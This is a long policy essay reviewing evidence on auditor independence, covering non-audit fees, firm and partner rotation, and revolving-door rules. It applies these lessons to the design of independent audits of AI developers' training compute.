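A company restates its accounts when it admits that figures it published were wrong. Restatements are better evidence for judging an auditor than unusual accruals are, because someone has established that an error existed.

In *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*, Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) matched each company that had restated its accounts for 1995 to 2000 with one that had not restated but had the same auditor, similar revenue and the same industry. The audit firms supplied detailed fees under confidentiality agreements, which let the researchers separate the kinds of service. An interim sample, which Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2003) described in a letter to the SEC, had 382 restating and 443 matched companies, with fees from six of the seven largest audit firms.

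The results don't fit well with Congress's list of banned services. Fees for two of those services, designing financial information systems and internal audit, had no significant link with restatements, while fees for unspecified services had some link. Companies that paid their auditor more for tax services, which Congress left legal, restated less often. Kinney and colleagues found these patterns mainly among the larger companies.

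Their letter asked the SEC not to restrict tax work yet. They could not say why tax work was associated with fewer errors, because they had not asked the firms for a breakdown of tax fees. An accountant who prepares a company's tax return has to reconcile the profit in the accounts with the profit declared to the tax authority, and may catch mistakes while doing so. Well-organised companies may also both spend more on tax planning and make fewer mistakes.

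Restatements can also miss the errors that the ban on self-review is meant to prevent. Suppose an audit firm installs accounting software that records sales too early, then audits the accounts without noticing. Unless somebody else finds the error, the company never restates, and its accounts are counted as good. Kinney's data therefore cannot show whether the lack of a link between systems work and restatements means that self-review does no harm or that auditors miss their own errors.

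### Does consulting teach the auditor anything?

Defenders of joint provision, where one firm sells a client both the audit and other services, argue that the other work improves the audit. Consultants learn how the client's business runs, and the auditors can use that knowledge to find problems faster or for less money. Researchers call this knowledge spillover. Defenders also argue that a firm with a wide range of clients and services has a larger reputation to lose, so it should be less willing to risk it for one client.

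Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi argued in *Implications of Section 201 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act* (2005) that an auditor who discovers a weakness knows a lot about how to fix it, but would be auditing its own work the following year if it helped. The client may therefore have to pay somebody else to learn the same things. They also worried that the ban might hold back continuous auditing, in which the auditor's tools test transactions as they happen and so are closely connected to the client's own systems.

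The economist Dan Simunic pointed out in 1984 that if selling audits and other services together saves money, the audit firm may keep part of the saving as profit, which gives it another reason to hold on to the client. The same contract can produce both spillover and leniency, and a study of fees measures only their net effect.

Tax work offers the best evidence of spillover. Besides Kinney's result, Habib's table includes a study by Robinson (2008) of 209 companies that filed for bankruptcy. Those that spent relatively more on tax services were more likely to have received a going-concern warning beforehand. (Habib appears to have entered this result with the wrong sign, as evidence of harm, but the sample is too small to move his average.)

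The evidence is weaker for services other than tax. One theory holds that services a client buys every year should give the auditor more useful knowledge, and threaten independence less, than one-off projects. *Characteristics of auditors’ non-audit services and accruals quality in Malaysia* tested this on 1,117 observations from 2009 to 2011. Contrary to the theory, every type of recurring service was associated with lower-quality accruals. The result may not hold in countries with different companies and courts, but it counts against a general claim that auditors learn enough from consulting to outweigh the conflict of interest.

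### What a correlation of 0.02 can hide

Habib pooled 42 studies with about 89,000 observations in total. He converted each result into a correlation, which was positive if higher non-audit fees went with worse financial reporting. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect link, and 0 would mean no link.

| What the studies measured | Number of studies | Average correlation with non-audit fees |
|---|---|---|
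| Abnormal accruals | 14 | 0.01 |
| Audit opinions and shareholder votes on the auditor | 14 | 0.03 |
| Slowness to report bad news | 3 | −0.03 |
| Restatements | 3 | −0.03 |
| Distrust by investors and lenders | 8 | 0.03 |
| All studies | 42 | 0.02 |

The overall figure is statistically significant but tiny. Habib concluded that regulators may have put too much weight on restricting other services.

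Three of the 14 studies in the second row measure how many shareholders voted against the auditor or abstained, not audit opinions. Their correlations (0.22, 0.25 and 0.45) are among the largest in the collection. Without these three studies, the row's average falls from 0.033 to 0.019, and a single Australian study accounts for nearly three quarters of the remaining average.

The firmest evidence in the table concerns independence in appearance. Where non-audit fees were high, share prices responded less to profit announcements, and shareholders were more likely to vote against the auditor. One study, Nam (2006), found instead that companies that bought more non-audit services had a lower cost of capital. The other results may only show that Enron's collapse had made investors suspicious of consulting, whether or not the audits were worse. A regulator that cares about public trust can still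 count those results in favour of a ban.

The table's implications for independence in fact are less clear, because companies choose how much to buy from their auditor, and that choice depends on things that also affect their accounts. A cautious board may limit its auditor's other work and also insist on careful bookkeeping, which would make the limit look more useful than it is. Growth can also distort the comparison, as Reynolds and colleagues showed. In *Non-Audit Services and Financial Reporting Quality*, Koh, Rajgopal and Srinivasan tried to avoid the confusion of the Enron years by using fees disclosed in 1978–80. Habib reports that their 1,260 observations gave no evidence of harm, but companies chose what to buy in those years too.

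Researchers also disagree about which measures to compare. Nobody can observe an audit's honesty, so researchers use accruals, warnings or restatements as proxies. Habib's statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the 42 studies all estimated the same effect, and grouping them by measure, as in the table, explained only 14% of the variation between them.

The fee measures also have problems. Most of the studies use the non-audit share of total fees. If auditors go easy because they fear losing income, their total income from the client should matter at least as much, but with total fees Habib's average correlation falls to 0.009 and is no longer significant. The non-audit share also depends on how fees are classified. When the SEC changed its fee categories, companies had to reclassify their 2002 fees. The Cato Institute's *Can fee disclosure be trusted* compares the two versions for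 501 companies, and 37% of them reported a higher audit fee for the same year under the new categories, by 18% on average. A PCAOB board member had feared a similar problem with partial bans. In the PCAOB's *Statement on Proposed Ethics and Independence Rules*, she recalled that she had once wanted to ban all non-audit work for audit clients, because allowing only some services would encourage "definitional game-playing". She added that a discussion of tax services had since influenced her thinking.

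The most serious problem with this evidence is that the failures people fear are rare. Suppose a disaster like Enron strikes 1 in 1,000 companies that buy few other services from their auditor and 2 in 1,000 that buy many, and that half of all companies belong to each group. Heavy buyers have twice the risk, yet the correlation between heavy buying and disaster is only about 0.013, lower than Habib's "negligible" average. Among 3,000 companies, roughly the size of Frankel's sample, we would expect three disasters in one group and one or two in the other, and no statistical test could distinguish that difference from luck. A small correlation is therefore poor evidence that bans are pointless, though this example doesn't show that consulting causes disasters.

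### Auditors who believe their own judgments

Experiments avoid the problem of companies choosing what they buy. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave five short cases to 139 auditors at one of the Big Four firms. In each case a company proposed an accounting treatment that pushed at the limits of the rules, which gave no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half read that they worked for an outside investor considering buying a stake in the company.

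Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. A gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Over five cases, it works out to an average of 0.4 extra approvals per auditor. When the auditors gave their own view of the right figure, those who imagined working for the company again favoured it, but that gap was not statistically significant.

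This is a small effect from a single experiment, but the conditions should have made it hard to find. No money was at stake, the client was imaginary, and the consent form carried the title "Auditor independence and bias". The auditors had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, and several said they were worried that their old firm's fate would reflect badly on them, so they were probably more on guard than most auditors against pleasing a client.

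Moore and colleagues then tested whether people know when they are biased. They put 112 paid volunteers into groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and had them value a company for sale. The agents first gave a public opinion in their side's interest, then a private estimate to the experimenters, who paid an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of a panel of professors' valuation of $14 million. Agents who had knowingly slanted their public opinion could therefore have corrected it in private. The private estimates still leaned towards the agent's side, both in this experiment and in a third that varied how close the agents were to their clients. Moore and colleagues concluded that the participants believed their own biased figures.

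Three dollars is a weak incentive to be accurate, and most of the volunteers were not auditors. Still, if the finding holds for professionals, good intentions and codes of conduct will not do much, because auditors cannot correct a bias they don't notice. The finding supports a ban on roles in which the auditor argues for the client. But the bias in the first experiment depended on who had hired the auditor and did not involve consulting, so an audit firm that sells nothing else could still be biased because it works for the company it audits.

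### After the bans

American public companies now buy far less non-audit work from their auditors. *Auditor Independence*, a law review article on the US rules, puts such work at 18% of the fees these companies paid their auditors in 2021, compared with about half in Frankel's sample. But the bans still have to be enforced. In 2019 the SEC alleged that PwC, one of the Big Four, had broken the independence rules in nineteen engagements for fifteen companies by selling services that auditors may not provide.

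*Long term trends in non‐audit fees and audit quality*, by Biswas, Griffin and Lont, uses a method meant to reduce errors in measuring the threat that fees pose to auditor independence. It finds that companies with higher non-audit fees received fewer going-concern warnings around the time of the 2002 act, and that restatements were also higher then. The later trends in both measures are consistent with better audits. This contradicts DeFond's finding of no link and is the strongest recent support for the view that Congress was right to ban the services. But the PCAOB also began inspecting audit firms around then, and Andersen collapsed, which presumably frightened the surviving firms. The data do not separate the effect of the bans from the effects of these other changes.

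The EU's reform came later and included the cap on fees for permitted services. Milieu, CEPS and Europe Economics' *Study on the Audit Directive* (2022), written for the European Commission, identified 234 companies whose non-audit fees were above the 70% limit in 2015, before it applied. By 2018 more than half of them were below it, but another 84 companies were above it. If all 234 stayed in the sample, the number above the limit may have fallen by as few as 34, to 200. Companies over the limit in 2018 weren't necessarily breaking the law, because the cap applies only after three years of such sales, counted from 2016 at the earliest.

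Most companies in the study had also set internal limits stricter than the law's. Members of audit committees told the researchers that these limits had contributed a lot to auditors' independence and somewhat less to the quality of audits, and that they had reduced competition for at least some companies. The study concludes that the reform made auditors more independent. But its evidence on services is a change in what companies bought and the opinions of the people who approve the purchases, neither of which measures whether auditors became stricter.

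### What a compute audit would change

Accounting researchers rely on proxies partly because profit depends on guesses about the future, such as whether customers will pay. A completed training run, by contrast, used a definite number of operations. If the developer has kept its logs, a second team can recalculate that number a year later and learn whether utilisation was 30% or 35%.

A regulator could recheck audits chosen at random. This would avoid a weakness of restatements, which reveal only the errors that somebody happened to find. It would also show whether the errors overstate or understate the true figure. Honest mistakes should fall on both sides of that figure, while a lenient auditor's should mostly fall below it, especially near a legal threshold. Regulators could then compare auditors that sell other services with auditors that don't, and measure leniency more directly than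 anyone has with financial accounts.

Regulators would need to recheck many audits to detect bias from conflicts of interest. Suppose that when independent auditors make errors, they underestimate computing power half the time, while conflicted auditors do so 70% of the time. A regulator would need roughly 90 rechecked audits with errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. This could take years, since only tens of models are expected to pass the EU threshold soon. Measuring the size of the errors as well could reduce the number of audits needed, but lawmakers will still have to decide about bans before they have this evidence, as Congress did for financial auditors.

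A second team rechecking an audit would face the same vague counting rules as the first, for example on abandoned runs or merged models, and it could not recheck a run that the developer never declared. In financial auditing, outside events such as a client's bankruptcy can also expose a bad audit, whereas a developer that understates its compute can keep doing business as before.

The self-review problem carries over most directly to compute audits. An audit firm that had built a developer's compute records would know them well, and the tax results suggest that such knowledge is sometimes useful. But if the records leave out a group of chips, a recheck that uses the same records will miss them too, so the team doing the recheck needs evidence from another source, such as power use or the cloud company's billing data.

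Moore's cases also resemble the compute auditor's job, since in both the client proposes a figure, the evidence is unclear, and the auditor has to accept or refuse it. Moore and colleagues varied the order of the questions so that some participants worked out their own figure before they saw the client's, but this made no significant difference to how far they leaned toward the client.

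## How long should one partner or firm audit the same client?

The auditors in Moore's experiment leaned towards a client they had never met, whereas in practice auditors often keep a client for decades. In 2003 the average Fortune 1000 company had used the same audit firm for 22 years, according to *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a study by GAO, the agency that investigates for the US Congress. About a tenth had kept their firm for more than 50 years.

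The familiarity threat grows the longer an auditor serves a client, and a client that might stay for another 20 years is worth far more to the firm than next year's fee. But an auditor needs time to learn how a company works, and a new auditor may miss things that a longer-serving one would notice. The United States limits how long individual partners may serve a client but sets no limit for firms. The European Union limits both.

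### Five years for an American partner

From 1978, the American accounting profession's own rules required firms to rotate their lead partners, at first after five years and later after seven, followed by two years away. After Enron, Section 203 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made rotation a legal duty and restored the five-year limit. A firm may not audit a public company if its lead or reviewing partner has worked on that company's audit in each of the previous five financial years.

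Congress did not say how long the partner must then stay away, so the Act's wording would have allowed a partner to return after one year. The SEC set the minimum at five years in 2003.

The SEC first proposed five-year rotation for nearly every partner on an audit team. PwC replied that it would have to move 181 partners in 88 countries for a single multinational client. Others warned that some countries had few partners who knew American accounting rules, and that specialists in tax and valuation were scarce everywhere. The SEC accepted many of these objections. Besides the lead and reviewing partners, its final rule covers only partners who make significant decisions on the accounts or deal regularly with the client's managers and audit committee, and those who lead the audit of a subsidiary with at least 20% of the group's assets or revenue. These additional partners may serve for seven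 years and must then stay away for two. Specialists and the technical experts at a firm's national office do not have to rotate.

A partner who has led the audit of a large subsidiary for four years can lead the audit of the whole group for only three more, because nobody may serve as an audit partner on one client for more than seven years. Firms with fewer than five public audit clients and fewer than ten partners are exempt from these limits if the PCAOB reviews all of those audits at least once every three years.

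### Ten years for a European firm

Article 17 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014), the law that also contains the 70% fee cap, lets a partner stay longer than the American rule does. The key partners on an audit must leave within seven years and stay away for three. The firm must also replace its other senior staff on the audit one at a time.

The firm itself may audit a public-interest entity for at most ten years. Member states can shorten this limit, or extend it to 20 years if the company holds a public tender when the first ten are up, or to 24 years if it appoints two or more firms at that point to audit it jointly. The regulator can add up to two more years in exceptional cases. After that, neither the firm nor any member of its network within the EU may audit the company for four years, so a firm's French branch cannot take over from its German one.

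A company that holds a tender can reappoint its current auditor, so the extension to 20 years makes the incumbent compete with rivals on price and quality but does not guarantee a fresh look at the accounts. To encourage real competition, the regulation requires the audit committee to offer at least two candidates and say which it prefers, and it forbids tenders designed to shut out firms with a small market share. The reform also banned clauses in loan agreements that obliged a borrower to use one of the Big Four (Tysiac, 2014, *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU*).

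When a firm leaves, it must let its successor see the detailed reports it gave the audit committee in earlier years, along with what it told the regulators. This handover costs little and addresses the main objection to rotation, that a new firm starts out unfamiliar with the client.

### Why American firms have no limit

Congress considered firm rotation in 2002 but, after heavy lobbying by the accounting industry, limited only how long a partner could audit the same client, according to Treasury & Risk's *a new spin for audit* (2011). Congress asked the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office) to study firm rotation.

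The GAO surveyed audit firms and large companies, and received replies from 74 of the 97 firms with at least ten public clients and about 60% of the Fortune 1000 companies in its sample. Nearly all of them thought the costs of firm rotation would exceed the benefits. About 79% said that changing firms raises the risk of a failed audit in the early years. Of the audit firms, 59% said they would probably move their best staff to other clients as the end of a term approached, and that this would make a failure more likely.

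These opinions came from firms that stood to lose clients and companies that would have to pay, but most of the investors, bank regulators and consumer advocates the GAO interviewed agreed with them. From the survey answers, the GAO calculated that changing firms could add between 43% and 128% of a normal year's audit fee. But audit fees at the large companies it checked were only about 0.04% of operating expenses, so even the highest estimate comes to roughly 0.05% of expenses in the year of the change.

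The GAO's better argument was that companies had few auditors to choose from. The Big Four audited public companies accounting for 99% of sales, and most large companies would not consider any other firm. Once industry expertise and the new bans on other services had ruled out some of the four, a company might have "1 or 2 real choices" left. The GAO advised the SEC and PCAOB to see how the 2002 reforms worked before going further.

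In August 2011 the PCAOB (2011) reopened the question of firm rotation with a concept release, a document that asks for comments before a regulator proposes a rule. The board's chairman, James Doty, said that term limits might reduce the pressure on auditors to protect long relationships with clients. The board asked whether to consider rotation only for terms of more than ten years, or only for the largest audits. It received more than 600 letters, many of them hostile, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB Plans Meetings Across U.S. on Audit Firm Rotation*.

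Congress then moved to stop the board. The JOBS Act of 2012 exempted newly listed "emerging growth" companies from any future rotation rule. On 8 July 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 for a bill to bar the PCAOB from requiring rotation at all. Its sponsor, Robert Hurt, told the House that such a rule would have "serious negative consequences for American businesses, investors, and consumers" (Congressional Record (2013)). No Republican opposed the bill and most Democrats supported it, according to The Accountant. The bill reached the Senate but went no further, and ProPublica's *H.R.1564* lists its last major action as 9 July.

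Even so, Doty told the SEC on 5 February 2014 that the board was no longer actively pursuing the project (WilmerHale's *PCAOB Ends Mandatory Rotation Project*), but the subject stayed on its list of activities. The EU adopted its ten-year limit ten weeks later. Both acted without waiting for good evidence, although some was available from countries that had already tried firm rotation.

### Firm rotation in Italy and Spain

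Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms periodically since 1975. In *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2015), Cameran, Francis, Marra and colleagues studied a period when a company appointed its auditor for three years and could renew the appointment twice, for up to nine years in all. They compared audit fees, audit hours and the quality of reported profits at different points in this cycle.

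The study found that departing firms charged about 7% more than normal in their last year and did not cut their hours, although the American firms had predicted that they themselves would. New firms charged about 16% less than normal in their first year while working about 17% more hours. If a normal audit costs €100,000 for 1,000 hours, the new firm collects €84,000 for 1,170 hours, or €72 an hour instead of €100. New firms later raised their fees by enough to more than recover the discount. Profit figures were also of lower quality in a new firm's first three years than afterwards, and the study found no offsetting improvement.

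The discount matters for independence because a firm that starts at a loss needs to keep the client long enough to earn the money back. It therefore has a stronger reason to avoid disagreements in its early years, when it also knows the least about the client.

Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, studied how Italian auditors behaved as mandatory rotation approached. An auditor could be renewed after its first and second terms but not after its third. The authors predicted that auditors would be stricter in the third term, when they had no renewal to seek, and abnormal accruals were more conservative in those final three years.

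This pattern is the best evidence that a fixed end date makes an auditor more independent of its client. But a firm in its third term has also had six years to learn the client's business, and that knowledge would produce the same pattern. The two explanations are hard to separate with the Italian data because the rule covered every listed company, so there were no similar companies whose auditors could stay on to compare against.

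Spain comes closer to separating the effect of expecting to lose a client from the effect of actually changing firms. A 1988 law limited audit firms to nine years with a client, but Spain repealed the limit in 1995, before any firm had reached it. Ruiz-Barbadillo, Gómez-Aguilar and Carrera (2009), in *Does Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation Enhance Auditor Independence?*, studied audit reports on financially distressed companies between 1991 and 2000. If the prospect of keeping a client indefinitely makes auditors lenient, they should have issued more going-concern warnings while the limit was in force, but they did not.

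The Spanish test also has a weakness, because auditors in 1993 were still several years from the nine-year limit. They had those years of fees to protect and may have doubted that the law would last. Still, the evidence from the two countries gives little support to the idea that rotating firms makes auditors less lenient, and the Italian evidence is fairly clear that rotation is expensive.

### What happens when only the partner changes

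Researchers long could not easily study partner rotation in the United States because companies did not publish the partner's name. In *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* (2017), Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans found names in the letters that companies exchanged with the SEC about their filings, and compared companies before and after a change of partner. New misstatements were about as common as before, but companies discovered and announced more restatements. They also set aside more against tax benefits that they might never be able to use, a cautious choice. This is probably because a new partner notices old errors and questions old assumptions.

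Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, had better data. They used the partner names, hours and fees that the PCAOB collects for its inspections, which covered a large cross-section of public companies over many years. They found no sign that audits got worse over a partner's five-year term, and little sign that they improved when a new partner arrived. Hours fell and fees rose over the term, which suggests that each new partner spends time learning. The researchers believe that firms work hard to make partner changes smooth.

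These two results conflict less than they seem to. A new partner may find old errors at a few companies without changing the average. An audit firm that plans a smooth handover, choosing the successor early and perhaps from the existing team, may also lose some of the benefit of a fresh look.

The strongest evidence for partner rotation comes from China, where the partners who sign an audit report must leave the client after five years. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) compares companies' audited profits with their pre-audit figures, which researchers elsewhere almost never see. The difference is what the auditor made the client change. Auditors required changes significantly more often in a new partner's first year and in a departing partner's last year.

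The result for the last year is more interesting because a departing partner has no new knowledge or fresh perspective, but does know that a colleague will soon review the files. This suggests that rotation may work partly because auditors expect somebody else to check their work. If so, a regulator could get the same effect by having somebody check it more often.

Richard Hatfield, an accounting professor who worked with two colleagues to compare the two kinds of rotation, told Treasury & Risk that moving from partner rotation to firm rotation would bring little benefit. The studies above mostly support him.

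### Europe after the reform

The Milieu, CEPS and Europe Economics study describes what happened after the EU limited how long a firm could audit the same client. More than half of the auditors in one part of the study had changed between 2016 and 2020. Audit committee members said that rotation had improved quality, independence and competition, and auditors agreed to a lesser extent. Most companies that had not previously held regular tenders paid less for their audits afterwards, although the Italian discounts are a reason to wait a few years before calling this a saving.

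The reform was also meant to reduce the Big Four's dominance, but it did not. Companies often invited smaller firms to tender, but the larger and more international the company, the less likely those firms were to bid or to win. The Big Four's market share stayed high, which means that companies mostly switched from one Big Four firm to another.

The study's comparison of market shares stops at 2018, but transitional rules let companies that had kept the same auditor longest renew the engagement until June 2020, and those that had kept one for between 11 and 20 years renew until June 2023. Later data could therefore show more movement. There is little reason to expect more small firms to win large audits, though, because forcing a company to leave its auditor does not help another firm acquire staff in 50 countries.

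### Four qualified firms, two of them barred

A new compute auditor must learn how the developer's clusters are laid out, what the job labels mean, which software records utilisation and where that software goes wrong. Its staff also need permission to see logs that reveal how the developer trains its models, and some may need government clearance if the same clusters run defence work. Each change of firm exposes this material to more outsiders, some of whom will go on to audit a competitor.

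An audit at the second of the levels that Brundage and colleagues describe costs around $1 million. If the GAO's range carried over, each change of firm would add between $430,000 and $1.28 million. That would raise the annual cost of audits by 4% to 13% if spread over a ten-year term, or by 14% to 43% over a three-year term. Changing compute auditors could cost more than this, because there is no common standard for training logs yet. But developers replace their chips and rebuild their software every few years, so a compute auditor's knowledge of a client goes out of date faster than an accountant's does, and less of it is lost when the firm changes.

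The shortage of firms is a harder problem. Suppose only four firms, A, B, C and D, are qualified to audit compute. A audits a developer, C built that developer's compute accounting system, and D advises on its safety policies. Rules like those for financial auditors would bar C and D, so only B could replace A.

Rotation between two firms, A and B, barely works under the EU's limits. A audits for ten years, B audits for the next ten, and A can then return. But in year 11 the audit committee must propose two candidates and has only B, so B can charge almost any price. Neither firm has much reason to fear a rival, and each can expect to get the client back.

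Shorter terms make things worse. If *n* firms are eligible, each may serve *T* years and each must then stay away for *G* years, the developer always has a legal auditor only if

(n − 1) × T ≥ G

While one firm sits out its required gap, the other eligible firms must be able to cover the audits. With two eligible firms and a four-year gap, each term must therefore last at least four years. If a lawmaker worried about familiarity set three-year terms instead, firm A would audit in years 1 to 3 and firm B in years 4 to 6. In year 7 B would have to leave, but A would have been away for only three years, so nobody could audit the developer. With a third eligible firm, two-year terms would be long enough. With only A and B, if B also sold the developer consulting, A would be the only eligible firm and no term length would work.

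The developer could free D of its conflict by ending the advisory contract. Freeing C is harder, because the developer would still be running the system that C built. A developer that didn't want a stricter auditor could even deliberately disqualify every firm except its favourite by giving each of the others a small contract. A rotation rule would therefore need a second rule requiring the developer to keep at least one other qualified firm free of conflicts.

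### Rotating individuals

Partner rotation can work with only one audit firm, and the Chinese evidence suggests that it helps somewhat. But the SEC's rotation rule exempts specialists, who matter most in a compute audit. It exempts them because tax and valuation experts seldom deal with the client's senior managers and the lead partner makes the final decision. In a compute audit, the specialist is the engineer who reads the utilisation logs and decides whether an abandoned run counts, and a lead partner without the same training would have to rely on the engineer's judgment.

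A compute rule should therefore depend on what auditors do, not on their rank. Anyone who decides on utilisation, chip counts or what to exclude could serve for up to five years, with staggered departures so that somebody on the team always knows the cluster. This fits with Brundage and colleagues, who want a lead auditor to stay several years. Small firms may not have enough engineers to rotate them this way. The SEC exempts small firms if a public inspector reviews all of their audits, which is a sensible model here.

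Replacing the engineer who audits a client does not change the firm's interest in keeping that client, because the new engineer works for the same firm. The strength of that interest depends on the firm's other income, which is part of the question of who pays the auditor.

### Two firms at once

In a joint audit, two firms share the work and both sign the report. France has long required this of companies that publish group accounts. The main attractions are that the client would have to win over two firms instead of one, and that one firm can leave while the other, which already knows the client, stays.

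Deng, Lu, Simunic and colleagues (2014) built a theoretical model of joint audits in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* In their model, when a large firm and a small one audit together, each can save effort by relying on the other, and their combined evidence may be weaker than what one large firm would have collected alone. Denmark required joint audits of listed companies until 2005. Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen (2017) studied the repeal and found no clear difference in the quality of accounts between companies with one auditor and companies with two.

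Compute audits are well suited to a design that would reduce this free riding. Each firm could estimate the utilisation of the whole run from the raw logs and submit its estimate to the regulator before seeing the other's. Neither could then rely on the other's work, and an auditor that favoured the developer would have to explain why its figure was lower. This would double much of the work. It would also use both A and B in the example, leaving the developer with no replacement if one of them resigned.

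### A second auditor on a sample

A second firm can also check part of the first firm's work, as happened at Wirecard, a German payments company. EY had audited its accounts for about ten years when the Financial Times reported suspicions of sham business, and in October 2019 Wirecard hired KPMG to investigate. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not verify much of the profit from Wirecard's business partners. That June EY refused to sign the latest accounts, €1.9 billion of cash turned out to be missing, and the company collapsed within days. Germany responded in 2021 by abolishing the extensions beyond ten years and cutting partners' terms to five. A ten-year limit would barely have affected EY's time at Wirecard, whereas KPMG, with a narrow task, got results in six months. However, KPMG knew where to look because journalists had already pointed to the suspicious business.

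A routine check has to sample at random instead, and compute suits sampling quite well. Take the earlier example of 30,000 chips running for 120 days, at a utilisation of either 30% or 35%. Suppose that daily utilisation varies with a standard deviation of five percentage points. If the second auditor recalculates twelve days chosen at random, the standard error of its average is

5 / √12 ≈ 1.4 points

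The average will usually fall within about three percentage points of the true figure, which is enough to tell 30% from 35% with a tenth of the work. If the true figure were 31%, the auditor would need many more days to establish that it was below the legal line, which is a little above 32%.

Missing chips are also easy to catch. The 30,000 chips would sit in 3,750 servers of eight. Suppose the developer's records leave out 2,500 chips, or one server in twelve. If the second auditor picks 50 servers on the floor of the data centre and looks each one up in the records, the chance that it picks none of the missing ones is

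(11/12)^50 ≈ 0.013

so it would catch the omission about 99 times in 100. It has to start from the machines and not from the developer's list, and it would still miss a cluster that the developer never declared.

The four arrangements make different demands on the firms in the example:

| Arrangement | Qualified firms needed | Outsiders with access to secrets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm rotation | At least two, in turn | A full new team at each change | A newcomer knows least and may have underbid |
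| Rotating individuals | One | One or two new people at a time | The firm still wants to keep the client |
| Joint audit | Two at once | Two full teams throughout | Each firm may lean on the other, and none is left in reserve |
| Second auditor on a sample | Two, one of them for a short task | One full team and a small one | It cannot find undeclared clusters |

With so few qualified firms, the best combination looks like rotating the individual auditors and having a second firm check a sample of the work. Together these provide a fresh look and the expectation of being checked, the benefits of rotation with the strongest evidence, without forcing the developer to hire a firm that has never seen its cluster. If firm B checks firm A's work, B would still need oversight, because it might exaggerate A's mistakes to win the contract, or overlook them if A was checking B's work at another developer.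 A public body could check the sample instead, as the GAO hoped PCAOB inspections would do for financial audits, provided it could recruit the engineers.

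## When may people move between an auditor and its client?

Partner rotation takes an auditor off a client's audit, but the client can still offer her a job. *The Auditor to Client Revolving Door and Earnings Management* (Geiger, North and O'Connell, 2002) cites a survey of 258 audit professionals who resigned from their firms during one year in the 1970s. Of these, 53 joined a client, and 42 of the 53 had worked on that client's audit. Before the American company Waste Management had to restate its accounts, every finance chief and chief accounting officer it hired had worked for its auditor, Arthur Andersen. A senior audit manager at PwC lobbied to become finance chief of the software company MicroStrategy while still working on its audit.

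The Independence Standards Board, a private body that set independence standards for auditors of US public companies until 2001, saw several dangers in auditors taking jobs with their clients. An auditor who hopes for such a job may go easy on the client before she leaves. Once there, she knows which tests her old firm runs and how to get around them. Her former colleagues may also be reluctant to challenge someone they like or used to work for.

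A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between an auditor and its client. American regulators resisted the idea for years. In 1993, when the accounting profession's association suggested a one-year wait for audit partners, the SEC replied that the rule would be very hard to enforce. In 2000, the Independence Standards Board also decided against requiring a wait, partly because it feared that fewer talented people would become auditors.

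### Section 206 and the SEC's version

Under Section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an accounting firm may not audit a public company if the company's chief executive, controller, chief financial officer, chief accounting officer or anyone in an equivalent post worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit within the year before the current audit began. The Act disqualifies the firm but does not stop the person from taking the job, so a company that wants to immediately hire a partner who worked on its audit as finance chief must find another auditor.

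The SEC widened this in 2003 to cover any "financial reporting oversight role", which includes directors and others who can influence the accounts. It also exempted people who had spent ten hours or less on the audit, such as a junior who counted inventory for a day, but not the lead or reviewing partners. A firm can also keep the client if a merger unexpectedly creates the conflict, or if, in an emergency, the audit committee decides that this is best for investors.

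The SEC measures the one-year wait in completed audits, so it can last much longer than twelve months. Suppose a company files its annual reports on 15 March 2003, 5 April 2004 and 10 March 2005. Anyone who worked on the audit between the first two filings must wait until after the third to take an oversight role at the company, or the audit firm loses its independence. An auditor who last worked on the audit on 24 March 2003 waits almost two years, but one who worked on it until 5 April 2004 waits just over eleven months. Either way, the firm completes one full audit without her before she takes the role.

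Under an older SEC rule, which has no time limit, a firm is not independent if a former partner or professional employee works for the client and still has a financial interest in the firm or can influence how the firm runs.

### Two years in Europe

Article 22a, which the European Union added to its *Directive 2006/43/EC* (2006) in 2014, restricts the individual auditor rather than the audit firm. A key audit partner must wait two years after leaving the audit of a public-interest entity, or one year for other companies, before joining the client's senior management, board or audit committee. Other staff of the audit firm who are licensed as auditors must wait one year. Unlike the American rule, Article 22a does not cover unlicensed staff, however many hours they spent on the audit.

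In 2021, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided when a person "takes up" a post. A Finnish auditor finished checking a listed company's 2017 accounts in February 2018. On 12 July 2018 he signed a contract to become the company's finance director, and he started work in February 2019, after another firm had audited the 2018 accounts. The Finnish regulator fined him €50,000.

The auditor admitted that he had not waited two years but asked for a smaller fine, arguing that he could not influence the accounts until he started work. The Court held that he took up the post when he signed the contract, so he had not waited at all. It reasoned that a contract, or even negotiations over one, could make outsiders doubt the audits he had already done.

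### Auditing a former employer

Moves from a client to its auditor need a different rule. A company's accountant who joins its audit firm might check her own work or protect her old colleagues. A look-back rule therefore bars her from that client's audit for as long as her earlier job could affect it.

*Opinion of Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona* (2020), an advisory opinion in the Finnish case, quotes the EU's version of the rule, Article 22 of the same directive. People may not take part in an audit if they worked for the client during the period the accounts cover or during the audit itself, and this could create a real or apparent conflict of interest. An accountant who left the client in January 2026 could not audit its 2026 accounts, even if the audit lasted until March 2027. One who left on 31 December 2025 could in principle join that audit the next day, although the opening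 balances would partly be her own work.

Article 22 also bars anyone directly involved in an audit, including outside contractors working under the audit firm's control, from having a material, direct financial interest in the client. Auditors may own the client's shares indirectly through diversified funds, such as pension funds.

### Do companies that hire from their auditor have worse accounts?

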